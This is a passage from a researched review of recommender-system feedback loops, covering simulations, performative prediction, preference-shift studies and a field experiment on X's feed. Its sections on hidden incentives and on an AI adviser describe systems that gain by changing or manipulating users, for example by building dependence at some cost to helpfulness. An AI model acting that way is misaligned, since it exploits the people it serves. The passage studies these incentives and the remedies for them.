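When a system has many users and items, a feedback loop can also affect how similar users' choices are. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived in each round. Each user then chose one item she had not chosen before, based on how high the system ranked each item and her own fairly accurate estimate of how much she would enjoy it.

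The study compared four kinds of recommender. One ranked items by overall popularity, one by their attributes and one by what a user's friends had chosen. The fourth used matrix factorisation, the scoring method from the Netflix Prize. For comparison, the study also included random recommendations and ideal ones based on what each user would actually enjoy.

In one version of the experiment, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations. In the other, they trained after 10 such rounds and then again in each of the next 90 rounds.

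To measure how alike two users had become, Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = (number of items both users chose) / (number of items either user chose)

If two people have each chosen ten items and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the simulation subtracted the similarity that ideal recommendations would have produced for the same two users.

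When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them for a while, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing over the rounds without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items less were generally more similar to their nearest neighbours.

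This is good evidence that a loop can make behaviour more uniform when tastes don't change. It is weaker evidence that the uniformity makes people worse off, since unusual tastes might cause a user to get both poor recommendations and popular items. The recommenders that trained repeatedly also started with a fifth as much random data as those trained once, so retraining may not explain the whole difference between them.

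*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a tool for such simulations, repeats the experiment with 400 trials per recommender, working from the published description rather than the original code. Its figures do not match the original ones exactly, but the pattern is the same. The original result is therefore unlikely to come from a programming error, although both versions rest on the same assumptions about how people choose.

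### Simulations with real shoppers and listeners

Two more recent studies start from records of what real people bought or played. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 American volunteers. They grouped the products into 1,561 categories, such as vitamins, and used the first six months of data to set up a simulation, which then generated two years of purchases, day by day. Each simulated shopper bought as many items each day as the real person had.

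The central setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the shopper chooses for herself from a separate set of candidates, of which 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are items she has often bought before and 20% are new to her. The researchers tried seven recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 1 and retrained each one every month on the latest data.

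In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with eight recommenders, including four from the first study. They used data from a smaller group of 1,021 Amazon customers and from 366 users of Last.fm, a music service, whose records covered 9,254 artists. They again retrained the models monthly for two simulated years, but each model could learn from up to a year of recent data, rather than the four months used in the first study, as well as the original records.

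Both studies measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *d* items bought *w* times each, with an average of w̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items have the same number of purchases and approaches 1 when one item has nearly all of them. The researchers calculated it for each person's purchases and for total sales across all items, and treated a lower coefficient as greater diversity.

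The table compares an adoption rate of 0 with a rate of 1 at the end of the two years.

| Measure | Amazon (2025 study) | Amazon (2026 study) | Last.fm (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of each person's own choices | Fell by 11% to 35% | Changed mildly, in different ways for different recommenders | Fell sharply for all recommenders |
| Diversity of total demand | Fell for most recommenders, by up to 28% | Fell for most; in one case the Gini rose from 0.71 to 0.95 | Changed little |
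| Similarity between users | From 33% lower to 110% higher | More than doubled for three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15% |

The recommenders had very different effects. In the 2025 study, the 110% rise in similarity came from LightGCN, a model that uses the network of links between shoppers and products. At full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, a neural network, made shoppers 33% less alike and left the diversity of total sales roughly unchanged. It was also the most accurate model in offline tests, so a recommender can be accurate without concentrating sales.

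The rise in individual diversity came mainly from medium and heavy buyers, and diversity hardly changed for the lightest tenth of buyers. Since Barlacchi and colleagues included only people who had bought something every month, even their lightest buyers were fairly regular customers.

### How individual diversity can rise while demand concentrates

Each person's purchases can become more varied while sales as a whole become less varied. For example, a shop might have four customers who each buy six things a month: five of their favourite product, which is different for each customer (tea, soap, books or socks), and one packet of coffee. The shop sells five of each favourite and four packets of coffee, so its sales are spread almost evenly across the five products.

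Now a recommender suggests coffee to everyone, and each customer buys three of her favourite product and three packets of coffee. Each customer's purchases are more evenly divided, so the individual Gini falls from 0.33 to 0. But all the customers have moved towards the same product. Coffee accounts for 12 of the shop's 24 sales and each favourite for only three, so the Gini for total sales rises from 0.03 to 0.30.

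Something similar happened with the simulated Amazon shoppers. In one example using SpectralCF, another network-based model, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2. Purchases of electrical outlets, which fell the most, were 86% lower.

The word "diversity" can mislead here because the individual Gini measures how evenly someone divides her purchases among the products she has already bought, not how many different products she has bought. Someone who has bought two products ten times each has a Gini of 0. Someone who has bought one product ten times and nine others once each has a Gini of 0.43, so she counts as less diverse despite having tried five times as many products. Barlacchi and colleagues make a similar point about SpectralCF on Last.fm, where the lower Gini reflected people dividing their listening differently among artists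 they already knew, rather than really exploring.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The largest figures in these studies come from comparing no adoption with full adoption. Full adoption means that people never buy anything outside a list of 20 recommendations, which is implausible for a shop with a search box. It better describes a short-video feed, where people mostly watch what comes next, but neither study used data from one. In the 2026 Amazon simulation, similarity between shoppers also grew more than proportionally as adoption approached 1, so halving the effect at full adoption would overstate the effect at an adoption rate of 0.5.

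The simulated shoppers also ignore their own preferences when they follow the recommender, picking an item from the list with a probability that depends on the system's scores. At full adoption, the system therefore trains on purchases that it effectively made itself, and shoppers can't show that a recommendation was bad by refusing it, as real customers can. Chaney and colleagues let users choose by their own preferences and still found that they became too similar, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on shoppers ignoring their preferences, but its size might.

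It is also hard to tell how much of the concentration comes from the loop. Before the 2026 simulation began, the researchers measured what share of the Amazon items each model recommended to anyone. SpectralCF covered 1.7% of them, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4%, BPR covered 7%, and the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. The three models with the lowest coverage later concentrated demand most sharply and made shoppers most alike. An operator who checked coverage offline would have had a warning before the loop's first cycle.

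Neither study includes a version in which people followed recommendations but the models never retrained, which would help to separate the two causes. Both used monthly retraining, which is far less frequent than on Instagram's Explore. Neither varied how often the models retrained, which the 2025 study acknowledges is likely to matter.

In the 2026 study's simulations, the average individual Gini rose month after month at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop gradually narrows what each person consumes, and that the higher individual diversity seen at high adoption is illusory. But the recommender can't have caused the rise at zero adoption. A more likely cause is the model of how people choose for themselves, which takes 80% of its candidates from popular or familiar items and updates them every month.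 The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought five things once each starts with a Gini of 0, which can only rise from there as she repeats purchases.

The evidence on total demand is more convincing, at least for Amazon. Concentration there grew faster at first when adoption was higher, as one would expect if the recommendations were causing it.

### What data from real platforms confirm

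The Amazon and Last.fm records are real, but the two years of behaviour that the studies analyse are simulated. Amazon was already showing recommendations to the shoppers in its records, so even a simulation with an adoption rate of zero starts from habits that a recommender may have influenced.

Field experiments give more direct evidence than simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer. As in the simulation, recommendations based on what similar customers had bought made individual purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse. Other research, including a field experiment on Spotify by Holtz and co-authors, has found that recommendations make individuals' choices less diverse. The effect on individuals therefore seems to vary between services.

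These experiments show the effect of recommendations, which is not quite the effect of the loop. To isolate the loop, an operator would have to keep two groups of users apart for a long time, train a separate model on each group's data, and let only one of the models learn from reactions to its own recommendations. An ordinary A/B test doesn't do this, because both versions usually learn from all users. The most direct evidence of the loop is the apparent leak that Brennan and colleagues found between countries with different recommenders.

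### When a loop is harmless or corrects itself

Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it dampens one, whether or not anyone likes the result. Pagan and colleagues think it more useful to ask what state a loop settles into, and some loops settle into a good one. In their simulation of the feature loop, two groups were equally interested in a video, but the system's records understated one group's interest by 0.2. New clicks corrected the records, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. The loop helped here because each click gave the system more information about what people wanted.

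The model loop also corrected itself, but more slowly. The system began with a model that made the same prediction for everyone. It soon learned to predict the keener group, who got most of the recommendations, but kept making large errors about the other group. Those errors eventually faded because random variation in the records sometimes made a less interested user look keen, so the system recommended the video to her and learned from her reaction. Deliberate exploration should correct such errors faster than this accidental kind. However, the simulation had only one video, so it doesn't show how much exploration a platform with millions of videos would need.

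Because overestimates correct themselves, an operator can also give every new video a generous starting estimate. The app will then show the weak videos for a while and collect the data that lowers their estimates. Fewer good videos will be stuck with estimates that are too low, as the cake lesson was. This is still exploration, and users will still see some poor videos.

Data that a system has selected can even be better than random data, as AutoRec's results in Krauth's simulations showed. Random ratings include many items that a user would never want, while a system that is already fairly good collects most of its data on items near the top of her list, where accuracy matters most. The best data would probably be mostly the system's own choices, with some random ones.

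Reactions to items that people find without the recommender also help. If people find the cake lesson through search or a friend's message, the app gets new data on it without exploring. A shop where many customers search for what they want is therefore better protected from the feedback loop than a feed that chooses nearly everything its users see.

A harmful feedback loop can level off. In the 2026 simulations, total demand concentrated more and more slowly as the months passed, which suggests that it was approaching a limit. But that limit may still be a bad outcome. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation, the sampling loop was stable once one group had shrunk to 9% of the users. An operator who looked only for sudden changes would have seen nothing wrong from then on.

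Pagan and colleagues' outcome loop also settled while the system was still misjudging people's interest. Showing the video to more people would not have corrected the error, because their clicks would have included the effect of the recommendation. To separate that effect from people's interest, the operator would have to choose at random who gets the recommendation and compare click rates with and without it.

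## When recommendations change the people they predict

A feedback loop can narrow what people watch even if their tastes stay fixed. But a recommender may also change those tastes, and so help to change the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

A model's predictions can improve because the model has learned more about people or because people have become easier to predict. Both reduce the measured error, so the operator can't tell from the error alone which has happened.

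Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The influence can also be beneficial, and sometimes it is the reason for making the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of predicting an illness early enough to prevent it.

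### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model instead. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the operator puts that model into use. The performative risk is the model's average loss, or error, on the data that it brings about:

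PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a change of model changes both the predictions and the behaviour they are compared with.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data it would itself produce. An operator can look for a stable model with the data it already has, but to find an optimal one, it would need to know how people would respond to models it has never released.

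Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for a click on a baking video. Let X be +1 for a viewer who has watched baking before and −1 for one who hasn't. The chance of a click is

1/2 + mX + eTX

Here *m* is how much the two groups differ initially. *T* is the model's only adjustable setting. The model predicts 1/2 + *TX*, so a larger *T* raises the predicted chance of a click for the first group and lowers it for the second. The number *e* measures how far people move towards the prediction, which might happen because the app shows the video more often to people the model predicts will click, and they come to like it. If *e* were 0, this would be ordinary prediction.

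Take m = 0.1 and e = 0.3. Before the model has any influence, 60% of the first group click and 40% of the second. Training on these data gives T = 0.1, which predicts exactly those rates. But once the model is in use, the first group's rate rises to 63%. Retraining then gives T = 0.13, which raises the rate to 63.9%, and so on in ever smaller steps. The formulas for the stable point and the optimum are

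stable T = m / (1 − e) = 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143

optimal T = m / (1 − 2e) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The table shows why they differ. The loss is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. It combines the randomness that would remain even if the model knew each group's click rate exactly with the model's error about that rate. The figures are for the first group, and the second group's are their mirror image.

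| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Loss from randomness | Loss from wrong rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (T = 0.1) | 60% | 63% | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| Stable (T = 0.143) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal (T = 0.25) | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The stable model predicts both groups' click rates exactly. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups but still scores better, because the exaggeration pushes their click rates further apart, to 67.5% and 32.5%. Clicks are easier to predict when the rates are further from 50%, and this improves the score more than the model's errors lower it.

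Ordinary retraining would not reach this optimum or stay at it. An operator that began with T = 0.25 and retrained would get 0.175, then 0.1525, and then values approaching 0.143. Retraining on clicks therefore gives some protection against models that perform better by changing people. An operator loses this protection by using a method that chooses models by their results after release.

"Optimal" also means only that the loss is as low as possible, whatever the loss measures. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that one loss can reward accurate predictions and another favourable outcomes. If the loss counted minutes not spent in the app, the optimal model would turn people into the heaviest viewers.

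### When retraining settles down

Retraining reached a stable point in the click example, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The first quantity, ε, is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most their distribution can shift for a given change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth.

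The other two quantities describe the loss, which can be pictured as a valley where each position is a possible model and the lowest point is the best one. Strong convexity, γ, is the valley's minimum curvature. If γ is large, the valley has steep sides and one clear lowest point, which moves little when the data change a little. Smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope can change as the model or the data change, so a smaller β means a smoother valley. Retraining therefore settles if people respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

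Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that is 0.3, five rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. A traffic forecast could work like this if every driver took the road that was forecast to be clear.

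Another theorem shows that a stable model is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. An operator that retrains until the model stops changing will therefore end up near the optimum if people respond weakly, but if they respond strongly, the stable model may perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that meets the condition for convergence but in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

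These theorems are certain only where their assumptions hold. The convergence result doesn't cover the models that big platforms use, because the loss of a large neural network is not convex in the network's settings. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what people saw before, which would be wrong if a feed leaves lasting effects. They also tried retraining in a simulation of loan applicants, which started from real credit records but used a formula for how applicants would respond.

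### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, look at how one user's interest changes over time. They call her interest degenerate if it moves without limit away from where it began, towards either fascination or disgust. In the simplest version, her interest μ in an item changes each time the system shows it:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

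The same feed can hook one person and bore another, depending on *k*. Suppose *b* is 0 and a person's interest starts at 1. If *k* is 0.1, her interest reaches 2.59 after ten showings and keeps growing faster. If *k* is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten showings and fades towards 0.

Jiang and colleagues also prove two theorems for interest that changes partly at random. The first gives sufficient conditions for weak degeneracy, which means only that a user's interest will sooner or later pass any given extreme. Above some level, her interest must always have some chance of rising, and below that level, it must always have some chance of falling. They describe these conditions as very mild, but the conclusion is mild too. It could hold even for a user whose interest always tends back to the middle, if rare and very large swings were possible, and her interest might take longer than a lifetime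 to reach a given extreme.

The second theorem is about interest that goes to an extreme and stays there. Jiang and colleagues add the condition that people who are already very keen on an item become keener on average, by at least some fixed amount each time, and that people who strongly dislike it come to dislike it more. If people are like that, we would expect them to end up at extremes. The theorem assumes this behavior rather than proving it, so we would need psychological research to find out whether people are like that.

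The simulations in the same paper show the recommender's part more clearly, because they hold the user's psychology constant and vary the system. A simulated user sees five items at a time from a stock of 100. Clicking on an item changes her interest in it by a small amount that differs between items, and not clicking changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Over 5,000 steps, a system that recommended at random changed her interests most slowly. Two standard methods that balance exploring with exploiting changed them faster, and a system that knew her current interests exactly was faster still. With every system except the random one, both the recommendations and her strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. An accurate recommender can therefore speed up changes in a user's interests more than a poor one.

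Exploration corrects mistaken estimates when tastes are fixed, but its effect is less straightforward when recommendations change those tastes. Adding a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge made her interests run to extremes faster, because random recommendations uncovered items more habit-forming than her existing favourites. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the process.

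Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedy was to combine continuous exploration with a stock of new items that grows at a steady rate, so that no single item comes up too often. The paper's "items" can equally be categories, and then this may not help much, because the new dieting videos a platform receives every day are all still about dieting. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the analysis treats users and items as independent of one another, whereas real recommenders use one person's clicks to decide what similar people see. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that nobody can observe a person's interest directly.

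### How selection can favour models that change people

Ordinary retraining could not reach the optimum in the click example. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show how a seemingly harmless change to the training method can make such solutions reachable. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of data that an algorithm causes through its own behaviour. A news recommender could shift its inputs by driving away readers who are hard to predict. It could also change the remaining readers' interests, and so how they respond.

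A recommender model has an incentive to change the people it makes predictions about if doing so would raise its score. This incentive stays hidden as long as training doesn't lead the model to act on it. A model that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation gets no credit for later improvements, so it will probably ignore them.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses each round to defect or cooperate. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point in the next round. The program trains only on the current round's points, so it should learn to defect, and with a basic training method it did. They then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their training settings. With large populations,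 the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the points were the same as before.

Selection over several rounds can favor cooperation because it picks up delayed benefits, but cooperation also appeared when selection between copies took place after every round. The researchers suggest that a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it receives the reward for that earlier cooperation and looks like a better program than it is.

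Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. An article in the top position increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Selection between copies of the model made predictions more accurate, but it also made both interests and readership change faster. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically shrunk to one type of reader. For models with more than 60% accuracy, selection led to more change in users than the basic method did at the same accuracy, while below that level it led to less. They stress that they built the effects on readers into the simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify such effects, not that real readers respond this way.

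An operator that runs several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best results over a month does something similar by hand. Each version in an A/B test usually keeps the same users throughout, so it gets credit for any change that has made those users easier to please. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, would prevent this by regularly moving each copy to a different environment, so that another copy benefits from the changes the first one made. It worked well in the simple games but not in the simulated news site.

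### Estimating preference shifts before release

To account for delayed effects, some recommenders use reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward over time, such as a user's engagement over many visits. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that this gives the system a direct incentive to change people's preferences. Users whose preferences are easier to satisfy, for instance because more videos cater to them, will engage more.

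It isn't clear how widely recommender systems use reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues point to work at YouTube and Meta and report large gains in real-world performance, while De Pasquale and colleagues describe the approach as still largely experimental and not widely deployed.

Carroll and colleagues propose that operators estimate how a new system would shift users' preferences before they release it. They train a model on past records to predict each user's next choice from what she has seen and chosen so far. The model makes each prediction by first estimating her current preferences, so it also learns how preferences tend to change. The operator can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a system nobody has used yet.

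It also needs a way to tell which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define this. Instead, they choose some changes that they are willing to trust, and measure how far a system departs from them. One candidate is how people's preferences would change if they got random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender at all. The distance is

D = Σ (value of each chosen item under her new preferences − its value under the trusted preferences)

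Suppose a woman on the new feed watches 20 videos of people arguing and values each at 0.9 on some scale. If she would have valued each at 0.3 after random recommendations, the distance is 20 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 12. If she would have valued each at 0.9 anyway, the distance is 0, because the feed served a taste she would have had without it.

The tests used simulated users whose behaviour followed an existing theory of how preferences change. The learned model predicted shifts almost as well as a method given the true rules. Reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a system optimised only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' measure, reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than the next-click system, which scored 40% worse than a system with a penalty for causing untrusted shifts.

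Carroll and colleagues accept that the measure would penalise a feed that gave someone a lasting love of Bach just as it would one that gave her a taste for quarrels, if neither would have developed under random recommendations. The measure is also hard to apply, because the learned model has to predict people's reactions to sequences of videos that the old system never showed, and the logs are least informative about those. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different past systems would help.

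### Influence that grows with use

A recommender system can change how much people rely on it, as well as what they want. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies this reliance with a mathematical model of an AI adviser that can only talk. Being able to ignore the adviser may not keep people safe, because they may ignore it less and less. For example, a driver who has followed good directions for a year may no longer be able to find the way without them.

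In the model, *r* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes according to

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)rₜ + h(1 − rₜ)

where *d* is how fast reliance fades and *h* is how strongly a message encourages it. In each round the adviser either gives the most helpful answer, with h = 0, or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. People who rely on the adviser approve of its messages more. If the system maximises approval, building dependence is therefore an investment that loses some approval now and gains a little in every later round.

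In Oberman's numerical example, whether building dependence is worthwhile depends on the length of the session. A dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 points and initially raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in each later round. A point in the next round counts for 95% of a point now, and reliance doesn't fade. In a 15-round session, one such message at the start gains about 0.097 points over the remaining 14 rounds, less than the 0.1 points lost. In a 16-round session, it gains 0.102. One extra round therefore changes the best strategy from never building dependence to building it. If the sessions never ended, the best strategy would be to build dependence for 64 rounds, until people followed 47% of the advice.

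A check at release would miss the adviser's later influence on the person, because that influence starts small and the conversation increases it. Oberman proves that resetting the system's influence often enough removes the incentive to build it up. A fixed limit on influence also restricts how much control the person can lose in future. Neither measure undoes what the person has already done on the system's advice.

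These results are theorems about a deliberately simple model and use no data from people. Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval, and the paper leaves changes in what people want to later work. The most useful point for a feed is that, with the same videos and users, a small effect on those users may be worthless to a system judged on one session but worthwhile to one judged on months of engagement.

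### A field experiment on X

None of these theorems and simulations shows how much recommenders change real people, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the best-documented field experiment since then, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without X's cooperation. The experiment relied on the choice X gave its users in 2023 between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

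The researchers recruited active users in the United States through a survey company and paid them to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest had been using the algorithmic one. The study therefore measured both the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and the effect of switching it off for people who were used to it.

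The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A rise of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The figures compare people who switched with similar people who did not.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (up to 1,206 people) | Switching it off (up to 3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
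| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Party allegiance and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect of switching to the algorithm runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect is probably real but may be small. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A breakdown by party suggests that Republicans and independents account for the effects, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure of this.

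Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists, and it increased conservative posts more than liberal ones. The posts it selected had several times as many likes, which suggests that it may have been choosing for engagement rather than politics. The experiment can't determine why the algorithm favoured these kinds of posts.

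### Whether the effect outlasted the algorithm

Switching the algorithm off didn't move attitudes back by a similar amount, which suggests that its influence persists after people leave it. This part of the experiment had three times as many people, so it would have detected a reversal of that size more easily. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by the accounts that people follow. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no such effect, because people kept following the accounts they had already found.

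The researchers also checked what people would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the seven weeks. For those who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher, a 60% increase. Using the algorithm had therefore changed their chronological feed too. This finding comes from the smaller group who ran the researchers' browser software, and its confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

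The experiment provides better evidence of a lasting change in who people follow than of a lasting change in what they think. Gauthier and colleagues observed new opinions in one group and a failure to revert in another, and the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with. They didn't switch the algorithm on for anyone and then off again to see whether the new opinions lasted. A press summary from Nature Asia therefore goes slightly further than the design supports when it describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. Adjusting for differences in age, education and other recorded traits gave much the same results, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

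If the effects do last, they are a problem for the basic mathematics of performative prediction, because the same chronological feed setting would produce different data depending on what people had used before it. If an operator then withdrew a harmful version and restored the old software, its users could remain changed.

The evidence has other limits. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly or always had. The platform could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone. The results also cover only X in the summer of 2023, and X has since published a different system.

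### The case that people get what they want

There is a good case that users' own demand explains most of what they consume, and that recommenders have little to do with it. People arrive with interests, and they search, follow, subscribe and skip accordingly. A feed that shows a football fan a lot of football may have learned his taste rather than created it. On this view, a different recommender would mainly change how quickly people find what they were looking for.

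During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies on Meta's platforms found that people saw a lot of content from like-minded sources, but found no effect on their attitudes. Studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles, feeds that close people off from other views. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which separated the effect of the algorithm from that of people's own choices and found that the choices mattered more. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can speed up or slow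 down the drift of someone's interests, but that the person's own psychology determines whether those interests drift at all.

The X experiment itself provides some of the best evidence for this view. On the chronological feed, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content that Democrats saw and 52.4% of what Republicans and independents saw, a gap of 47 points. The algorithm raised these shares by less than 4 points each, to 9.3% and 54.2%, and slightly narrowed the gap. A person's politics therefore predicted how conservative their feed was far better than their feed setting did.

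Seven weeks of using the algorithm also did not change people's party allegiance or their hostility to the other party. If people's identities are this firm, we would expect them to determine most of what people choose to watch and read.

This is persuasive about the present, but it treats people's current choices as a measure of what they independently want. About three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithm before the experiment, and it had probably suggested some of the accounts they followed. A chronological feed built from those accounts counts as the user's own choice, even if she would never have found them herself. The film site MovieLens raises the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that the films it recommended and the films people chose both became less varied over time, but such records can't show whether the system narrowed people's tastes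 or followed them.

The demand view also works best for large, settled differences, such as which party someone supports. It is weaker for opinions on matters people haven't thought much about. Gauthier and colleagues found their effects on opinions about current events, where attitudes are less rigid. X's own algorithm had no measurable effect on how people felt about the other party, but they cite an independent experiment that did change those feelings. It used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's feed.

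Differences between people's feeds probably come mostly from what people want to see, and to a smaller extent from recommendations, whose effect can accumulate. That smaller effect may still matter a good deal for control, because an operator can't choose who joins or what opinions they bring, but it is responsible for what its own system adds.

### What short experiments cannot detect

An experiment that switches an algorithm off can measure only the part of its influence that goes away within a few weeks. Lasting effects from before the experiment, such as changes to the accounts people follow, are present in both groups and cancel out. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may be why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect. This explanation is also consistent with experiments in which people left a platform and so stopped seeing posts from those accounts. Leaving Facebook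 in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving during the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Slow effects are just as hard to find. If a feed shifted some attitude by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the shift over seven weeks would be about 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero in either part of the X experiment. At that pace, it would reach 0.6 after five years, five times the overall effect that the experiment found. But it might instead stop after a few months, as people tire of the material. A seven-week experiment can't show which would happen.

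Averages hide large effects on a few people here, as they do in A/B tests. If 1% of users moved by one standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.01 standard deviations. To find those users, researchers need a very large sample or a good idea in advance of who they are.

Switching the feed for a few thousand people, like any small test, leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. Their friends still use the algorithm and pass on what it shows them, so the comparison doesn't measure the influence that reaches both groups.

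Finally, these experiments mostly measured political attitudes, because researchers and the public worry about politics. Finding no effect on party allegiance is very weak evidence about whether a feed makes someone keener on baking, gambling or extreme diets.

Some of these gaps would close if a platform randomly assigned new users to different feeds when they joined and kept them there for years. Nobody would have a history with the other feed, and slow effects would have time to appear. The results would still be hard to interpret, because people who disliked their feed would leave, and those who remained in each group would no longer be comparable. The operator would also have to keep an old or deliberately plain feed running all that time for users who might prefer the new one.

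## Engagement signals, stated wishes and the creators who follow them

A recommender can serve people badly without changing their tastes, because its operator may have set it to maximise the wrong quantity. Even with perfect predictions, the staff of a video app still have to decide which reactions the feed should aim for. They want people to see videos that are worth their time, but no log records whether a video was. So they use a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want, which is usually watch time.

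People generally watch a video for longer when they like it, so watch time is a reasonable proxy, but they also engage for other reasons. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that someone may reply to a post because it made her angry, click on it to find out what it is about, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

### Why the gap widens under optimisation

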